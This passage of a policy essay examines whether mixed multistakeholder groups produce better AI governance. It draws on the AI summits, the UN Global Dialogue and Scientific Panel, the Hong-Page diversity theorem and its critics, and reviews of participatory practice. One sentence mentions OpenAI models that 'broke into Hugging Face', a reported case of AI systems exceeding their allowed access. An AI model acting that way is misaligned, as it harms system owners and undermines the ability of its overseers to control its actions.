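| Developers and deployers | Keep checking for risks, with advice from outside, and remedy harm |
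| AI safety institutes | Look for harm to workers as well as technical risks |
| Civil society and affected communities | Take part early, before anyone deploys a system |

Like the Working Group on Internet Governance's lists from 2005, this assigns tasks without recording who can refuse them. It does better at identifying who has relevant knowledge. Mago and Tewari note that people who work in health, farming, education and peacekeeping are often missing from talks on AI rules, as are the translators and editors who shape the data for multilingual models. A translator might be the first to notice that a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language none of its developers speaks. The document also asks for fair pay and social protection for the gig workers who label data, which people discussing model safety might not think to propose.

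In March 2026 the project's leaders concluded that, over the four summits, governments had increasingly invited civil society to speak on panels but still largely excluded it from setting the agenda and making decisions. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox". They blame the format as well as the hosts, since the summits have no permanent secretariat, no settled way to choose the next host and no procedure for turning outside contributions into outcomes.

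These judgements come from participants who want a larger role and who did not trace individual proposals through the negotiations. The Global Network Initiative says that the participants' own project, MAP-AI, helped to open the summit through its work with the Indian government, and helped to shape companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI through its contributions to two expert groups. There is less sign that outsiders influenced what governments signed.

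For the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* calls for a formal role in drafting the agenda and outcomes, a review of past promises, and published explanations of how outside comments affected the result. Such explanations would make the finding about influence much easier to test. Swiss officials joined a MAP-AI workshop in May 2026 to explain their plans and hear suggestions, according to the group's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

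### The UN's forum and its scientists

The UN process has a written mandate, which the summits lack. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus. The resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, neither of which may deal with military uses of AI.

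The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Each year the panel summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

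The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, civil society and researchers can attend and speak. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that nobody negotiates this summary, which reduces its political weight, and rates the process "partly open" to civil society.

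The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who co-chaired the dialogue, held six months of consultations before its first meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to 4,200. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people and more than 1,000 organisations, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

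The panel presented its preliminary report there. It found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also argued that countries need the capacity to influence how AI develops, not just access to it. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That is a sensible way to protect a scientific body, but it means that the panel's 40 experts, who come from many fields and every region, add nothing directly to the range of solutions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report did not settle how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

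Civil society groups had plenty of proposals. Five coalitions set theirs out in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted:

- compulsory assessments of AI's effects on human rights and the environment
- minimum standards for how well AI performs for different groups of people in clinics, courts and welfare offices
- bans or moratoriums on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring
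- data about people who are largely missing from existing datasets, gathered with their consent
- a way for anyone harmed by an AI-assisted decision to challenge it

Most of these need public authority, so the groups clearly envisaged solutions involving governments, but they had few opportunities to discuss them with governments. The coalitions complained of limited direct contact and said that women and Indigenous Peoples, among others, were underrepresented. They also asked the UN to help participants get visas and to confirm speakers well in advance.

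The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of emerging agreement: AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit; human rights and children need protection throughout AI's life cycle; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The summary comes close to officially endorsing the first premise of the case for mixed groups, that capability and power lie with different actors. But none of the four areas identifies a use to ban or an actor who should stop it. Aneja and Gupta similarly found that the Dialogue and the panel's report seldom made clear which companies or governments were responsible for the harms they discussed. The 50-person workshop on open-weight models is still the better source for mapping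 who could do what about a fake sexual image.

The next meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the UN appointed co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea in October. They have a harder job than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to hold *intergovernmental* consultations to agree "common understandings" on priorities, taking other stakeholders' contributions into account. Other stakeholders can therefore speak freely when the result is a non-binding summary, but governments have reserved for themselves the consultations that must produce agreement. Later in 2027 the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel should continue.

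### A seat for each state or for everyone

Earlier AI rules came mostly from small groups of richer countries, such as the G7 and the OECD. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* quotes a World Economic Forum count of 118 countries that belonged to no significant international AI initiative. All of them have a seat at the UN. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, reports China's warning that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Many governments stressed the right of states to shape the scientific panel, while many Western ones wanted independent experts chosen on merit.

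The fear that rich companies will dominate mixed forums also has some basis. In June 2026 the French government invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders. In July the International Telecommunication Union started a commission that pairs heads of state with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and others. Few charities could get a comparable meeting, and civil society delegates were shut out of Modi's speech.

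But equal seats for states do not give everyone a voice. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined the statements made in Geneva and found that those by Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Those by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay did. Someone whose government uses AI to watch her would not gain much from a forum where only that government could speak for her.

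Defenders of mixed forums reply that companies have knowledge and control that states lack. Companies run most of the leading models and are the first to see when something goes wrong. Diplomats in Geneva could not have switched off the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. This is a good argument for requiring companies to provide information and carry out measures, but a weaker one for giving them a share in the decision, since governments can consult companies and then decide, as the EU did with its codes.

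It also makes governments sound weaker than some of them are, given that a US licensing demand led Anthropic to disable two of its models. The United States therefore has part of the power that the UN most obviously lacks, and does not want to let the UN use it. It sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva, but in September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council was discussing the safety of frontier models that day, including loss of human control, the summits' original concern.

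PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) suggests this resistance could fade. In 1953 nuclear capability was concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union, and inspections looked politically impossible. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency was operating four years later, because both sides came to prefer seeing what the other was doing. The comparison is encouraging, but the agency dealt with scarce physical material, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model.

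The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every state makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes agreement harder. Governments that want to move faster have chosen smaller groups. In summer 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States and 34 others issued a joint statement in favour of AI growth. China and the United States also made a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents.

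### What the meetings committed anyone to

The table covers the main results of the summits and the UN process. It classifies government declarations as governmental because carrying them out would require public authority or money, even if no government has yet used either.

| Result | Kind | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: a recurring scientific report on AI safety | Governmental | Nobody; it supplies evidence |
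| Seoul: companies' commitments on developing frontier models | Mainly social | Nobody; voluntary |
| Paris: leaders' declaration | Governmental | Nobody; China signed and the United States did not |
| New Delhi: leaders' declaration | Governmental | Nobody; no system for tracking progress |
| New Delhi: companies' commitments on multilingual AI | Mainly technical | Nobody; voluntary |
| UN resolution creating the Dialogue and panel | Governmental | The UN's own officials and the panel's members, on how the two operate |
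| Geneva: co-chairs' summary | None; a record of discussion | Nobody |

Non-binding results can still be useful. The safety report that governments commissioned at Bletchley is now a series, and a ministry that could not afford such a review can use it to write a law. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

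The UN resolution is the only text in the table that imposes duties, but it places none on AI companies. Its most specific requirement is that nominees to the scientific panel must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

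## Do mixed groups find more solutions? Theory, experiments and reviews

A case study shows what one group produced, but not what a different group would have produced on the same question. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change the group's membership and hold everything else fixed. People who argue for mixed groups often cite *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004), which uses a model to compare a team of the best individual problem solvers with a team picked at random.

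### A random team against the best team

In the model, every possible answer to a problem has a score, and each solver has a fixed method of moving from one answer to a better one. When one solver can't improve an answer any further, the next starts from that answer. The team stops when nobody can improve it.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates this with four answers and three solvers. Here the answers are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and the solvers have names:

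| Starting answer | Ana reaches | Ben reaches | Cleo reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *Average* | *75* | *69* | *69* |

Ana is the best solver, but a team of two people who both use her method averages 75, because both get stuck at 50. Ben and Cleo are each worse than Ana, yet together they average 81. If they start at 25, for example, Cleo takes them to 50 and Ben then takes them to 75. Ana and Ben always reach 100, while Ana and Cleo average only 75 because Ana can already make every move that Cleo can. Adding a different kind of member therefore helps only if that person can make progress from a point where the others are stuck.

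Hong and Page's theorem makes four assumptions about the solvers:

- None of them ever makes an answer worse.
- None of them finds the best answer from every starting point.
- For every answer except the best, at least one of them can find an improvement.
- One of them has a higher average score than all the others.

An organiser then draws solvers at random, and may draw the same one repeatedly. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are two numbers, *N*₁ and a larger *N*, for which a random group of *N*₁ solvers does better than the best *N*₁ out of *N*. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every method. If *N* is much larger than *N*₁, the best *N*₁ will all be copies of the best solver, who sometimes gets stuck, and they will get stuck in the same places.

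The theorem cannot apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to ban an app. It requires at least one solver who can move from the wrong answer to the right one. With only two answers, that solver would always be right, which the second assumption rules out.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, in which they arranged 2,000 answers in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved clockwise by one of them whenever that led to a better answer. If the longest step allowed is 12 places, there are 1,320 possible solvers. These are the average team scores over 50 trials:

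| Team size | Longest step allowed | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams won each time, but by only one to three points. The solvers were also close in ability. In one typical run, the best of all 1,320 scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation therefore supports choosing a varied team from people who are all fairly good at a task, but provides little evidence about adding people who cannot do it. Hong and Page also left communication and learning out of the model, and noted that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

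### Thompson's objection and the replies

The best-known criticism is the mathematician Abigail Thompson's 2014 paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She found that the theorem was false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two answers have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Suppose an organiser chooses a team from six solvers by rolling a die 50 times, so the same solver can be picked more than once. The team will almost certainly include all six. If the organiser rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the best 50, they will all be copies of one solver. It is unsurprising that six methods beat one, and employers don't choose staff from a pool full of identical candidates.

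Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. She reasoned that if diversity were the cause, teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure should do best. But those teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, rejects her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds considerable value in her point about randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested that point in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats the methods 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 as completely different although they use the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many different step lengths as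 possible. These teams clearly beat the random ones, which suggests that a team's success depends on how many different things it can try.

They also repeated the original simulation 1,000 times with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. But they argued that the "best" solvers were just lucky. Because the values were random, doing well on one problem did not predict doing well on the next, whereas a real expert can solve many problems of the same type.

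Grim and colleagues made neighbouring answers more alike, so that skill carried over between problems. Beyond a modest degree of this smoothness, random teams lost their advantage and the best solvers narrowly outscored them. In one setting, the best solvers scored 0.760 out of 1, against 0.756 for the random team. Allowing longer steps gave the solvers more methods to choose from and shifted the advantage back towards random teams.

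The simulations therefore support mixed groups on problems where past success is a poor guide and there are many approaches to try. Only some governance problems are like that. A lawyer who has drafted several privacy laws will probably draft the next one better than a random group would.

### When members want different things

All the solvers in Hong and Page's model agree on which answers are better, which is the first assumption Romaniega lists for the theorem. Stakeholders often disagree about this. Suppose Ana, the only solver who can get from the 75-point answer to the 100-point one, would lose money if the group adopted the 100-point answer. She may keep quiet, in which case she and Ben will stop at 75.

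The dispute may also be about what counts as harm. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, gives the example of genetically modified (GM) crops. Opponents may worry about human health, wildlife, farmers' livelihoods or corporate control of seeds. Better evidence on one of these will not settle how much weight the others deserve.

*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) models a group whose members judge by different standards. In the main set-up, 30 simulated scientists each choose an approach made up of ten design choices, and may score the same approach differently. In each round, they try changing one choice, then look at what their colleagues share and adopt anything they prefer.

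Groups with more varied standards explored more approaches, but this helped only when members shared freely. Useful discoveries were lost when members told only a few colleagues about the approach they currently preferred. The varied groups could outperform the uniform ones if everyone told everyone what they had just tried, including approaches they had rejected. In the main set-up, this required members to disagree on only about three in ten of the elements they scored.

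This suggests that the EU's muted plenaries and separate workshops for model providers were a real drawback, since a writers' group might have needed an idea that a company had discarded. But the simulated scientists share honestly and lose nothing by it, while a company may have good commercial reasons not to share. Each scientist is also free to settle on a different approach, and Michelini and Osorio measure success by how satisfied each one is with their own, whereas the participants in the EU process all had to share a single code. The model is therefore better evidence that disagreement can widen a search than that it helps a group reach a decision.

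### Opening up and closing down

Stirling distinguishes processes that close down a debate by producing a single recommendation from those that open it up by setting out the alternatives and what each would mean for different people. Participation does not guarantee openness, because a citizens' panel that has to reach consensus can hide disagreement just as a narrow expert assessment can. *Opening up or closing down?*, an earlier chapter by Stirling, applies the distinction equally to participatory methods and expert analysis.

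Stirling still expects opening up to lead to decisions, but wants them to be openly political instead of presented as the only scientific answer. For the range of solutions, this means recording options before the group bargains over them, because the final text of a consensus process does not show whether nobody thought of a missing option or the group rejected it.

Multicriteria mapping is a method designed to keep that record. It usually takes the form of separate interviews, which the STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* divides into four stages:

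1. The participant reviews a list of options and can add more.
2. The participant chooses the criteria for judging them.
3. The participant gives each option two scores on each criterion, one for pessimistic conditions and one for optimistic conditions, and explains the difference.
4. The participant gives each criterion a weight to show how much it matters.

An option's overall score is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights. Take two measures from the invented hiring example, and suppose for simplicity that the employer and the disability organisation agree on these scores out of 100, where higher is better:

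| Measure | Fairness | Affordability |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads every rejected CV | 60–90 | 20–40 |
| The tool ignores gaps in employment | 40–70 | 80–90 |

The disability organisation puts 80% of the weight on fairness and 20% on affordability, and the employer does the reverse. In the most pessimistic case, the organisation's score for having a recruiter read the CVs is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52. The full results are:

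| Measure | Disability organisation | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads every rejected CV | 52–80 | 28–50 |
| The tool ignores gaps in employment | 48–74 | 72–86 |

The employer clearly prefers to change the tool, even in that option's worst case. The organisation leans towards the recruiter, but its two ranges overlap a lot, so it might accept changing the tool if a trial went well. A simple vote would have recorded one preference for each option and would not have shown this possible compromise.

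Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, applied the method to GM oilseed rape. Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, a group that scrutinises genetic technologies. Twelve people from different sides of the British debate started with six options and could add their own. Three of the six were ways of farming without GM crops: organic, conventional, and a system designed to use fewer pesticides. The other three allowed GM crops under different kinds of control.

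The choice of options mattered as much as the scores. These participants had to compare GM crops with organic farming, which a regulator who asks only whether a GM crop is safe enough never has to do. Mayer and Stirling (2004) later argued in *GM crops* that experts alone should not decide which questions to ask and which comparisons to make. Asilomar and the Cambridge board both show how much such decisions can leave out.

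Twelve people cannot represent a country, and the study had no comparison group, such as twelve plant scientists. It does show that researchers can collect a broad range of views without getting participants to agree. A later project applied the method on a larger scale. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, 27 researchers in nine European countries interviewed more than 180 people about obesity, starting from 12 strategies. These included education, food labels, taxes, transport planning, technological solutions and reform of farm subsidies, and covered all three kinds of solution. However, the researchers chose the 12 strategies themselves, so the list's breadth does not show what the respondents would have thought of.

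### Experiments that count ideas

Laboratory studies test this more directly, although their participants are usually students. In *Ethnic Diversity and Creativity in Small Groups* (1996), Poppy McLeod, Sharon Lobel and Taylor Cox asked ethnically mixed and uniform groups to think of ways to attract more tourists to the United States. Judges rated the mixed groups' ideas as more effective and feasible, but members of the uniform groups liked their groups slightly more.

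This supports the claim about better solutions, but the students were in a quite different position from members of a multistakeholder body. They shared a task, had nothing to lose from any of the ideas, and differed in background but not in what they had the power to do.

Other experiments cast doubt on the value of the meeting itself. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe compared people who brainstormed together with the same number who worked alone and pooled their ideas afterwards. Those who worked alone produced many more ideas, mainly because people in a group have to take turns speaking and may forget or drop ideas while they wait.

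Given both results, it makes sense for a convener to recruit people who know different things and to collect their ideas separately before they meet. Multicriteria mapping does this, and so did Bell's journals and interviews with workers. Discussion may still help people combine ideas, as when a vendor and a disability organisation work out how to test a new version of a tool.

### Three reviews of practice

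Reviews of real initiatives show how much outsiders' ideas count once outsiders take part. The largest body of evidence comes from outside AI. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied multistakeholder initiatives, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose* in 2020 after a decade of research. The report examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for business conduct, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber.

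MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had not proved effective at holding companies to account, protecting the people whose rights were at stake or giving them a remedy. It found that these people rarely had a role in governing the initiatives, and that companies kept enough influence to block stronger measures. It still considered the initiatives useful for learning, dialogue and building trust.

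That last finding supports the case for mixed groups more than the report's title suggests. A body can help its members understand a problem and still fail to make a company change. But the review did not count the solutions each initiative considered, and it had no comparison set of similar problems that governments or companies had handled alone.

Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 participatory AI projects from published research and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). Most of the projects consulted people on limited questions, such as what they wanted from a system or how its interface should work. Few gave them a say in whether to build the system or what it should be for.

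These limits narrow the range of solutions. If the designers of a hiring tool ask an applicant only about the wording of its rejection letters, the applicant has little chance to suggest interviews instead of scores. Published projects probably also make participation look more common than it is, since a team that consulted no one would not have written a paper about participation.

Emma Kallina and colleagues compared advice with commercial practice in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). They analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI, surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten. The guidance recommended involving stakeholders to redistribute power, understand a system's social setting, anticipate risks and improve public oversight. In practice, companies involved them mainly to serve customers better and comply with rules.

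The vendor of a hiring tool might therefore interview dozens of recruiters but no rejected applicants. Kallina and colleagues relied on practitioners' accounts of their own work, so any bias probably favours the practitioners.

### Two exits

Members sometimes leave because the group will not adopt a measure they consider essential. In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, began talks on a privacy code for companies that use facial recognition. In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer advocates withdrew, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

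Those who walked out wanted companies to get people's consent before using the technology to identify them. To find common ground, they narrowed this to an extreme case in which a company would need permission to identify a stranger by name on a public street. They said they could not get the companies in the talks to agree even to that. Industry groups opposed a single consent rule for every use and preferred flexible rules that relied on openness about how companies used the technology. The agency said it was disappointed by the walkout, but that the talks had made progress and many participants wanted to continue.

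The remaining participants finished voluntary recommendations in June 2016. These encouraged companies to explain their practices, protect the data and consider how sensitive it was, but did not tell them to get consent first.

The talks failed because the group could not agree on a consent rule, not because it lacked ideas. Everyone knew about the rule, and it was feasible, since Illinois had required consent for face scans since 2008. This was the strongest measure the group had found, but it was dropped when its supporters left, so the 2016 recommendations could give the impression that a mixed group had found only mild measures.

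Access Now also resigned from the Partnership on AI partly over facial recognition, in October 2020. The organisation wanted a ban on uses that enable mass surveillance. It also said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. In its view, civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking.

The Partnership was never likely to call for a ban, because that would have meant lobbying governments, which it had not set out to do. Earlier in 2020 it had published an explanation of how facial recognition systems work, which could help legislators, without taking a position on a ban.

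The remaining members later produced the work on jobs, synthetic media and open-weight models, nearly all of which asks companies to act voluntarily. Access Now's absence may have had little to do with that, since the Partnership already worked by voluntary agreement before the resignation. The restrictions Access Now wanted had to come from legislators, and the EU's AI Act later banned most live facial recognition by police in public places.

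### What the evidence supports

The argument for mixed groups has four premises. The cases best support the first, that capability and power lie with different actors.

The second premise, that no single actor sees the whole spread, is probably true but largely untested. Workers in Bell's study knew things about their jobs that developers could easily miss. But none of these studies compared maps that different actors had drawn separately.

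The third claim, that a mixed group sees more, has conditional support. In Grim and colleagues' simulations, groups do better when they can try many different things, and in Michelini and Osorio's, they do better when they share even their rejected ideas. But real stakeholders have reasons to hold ideas back.

The evidence supports only part of the fourth premise. A wider range of knowledge can produce more options, and the tourism experiment suggests that it can produce better ones. Neither the models nor the reviews show that multistakeholder bodies reliably choose the better options or get anyone to carry them out.
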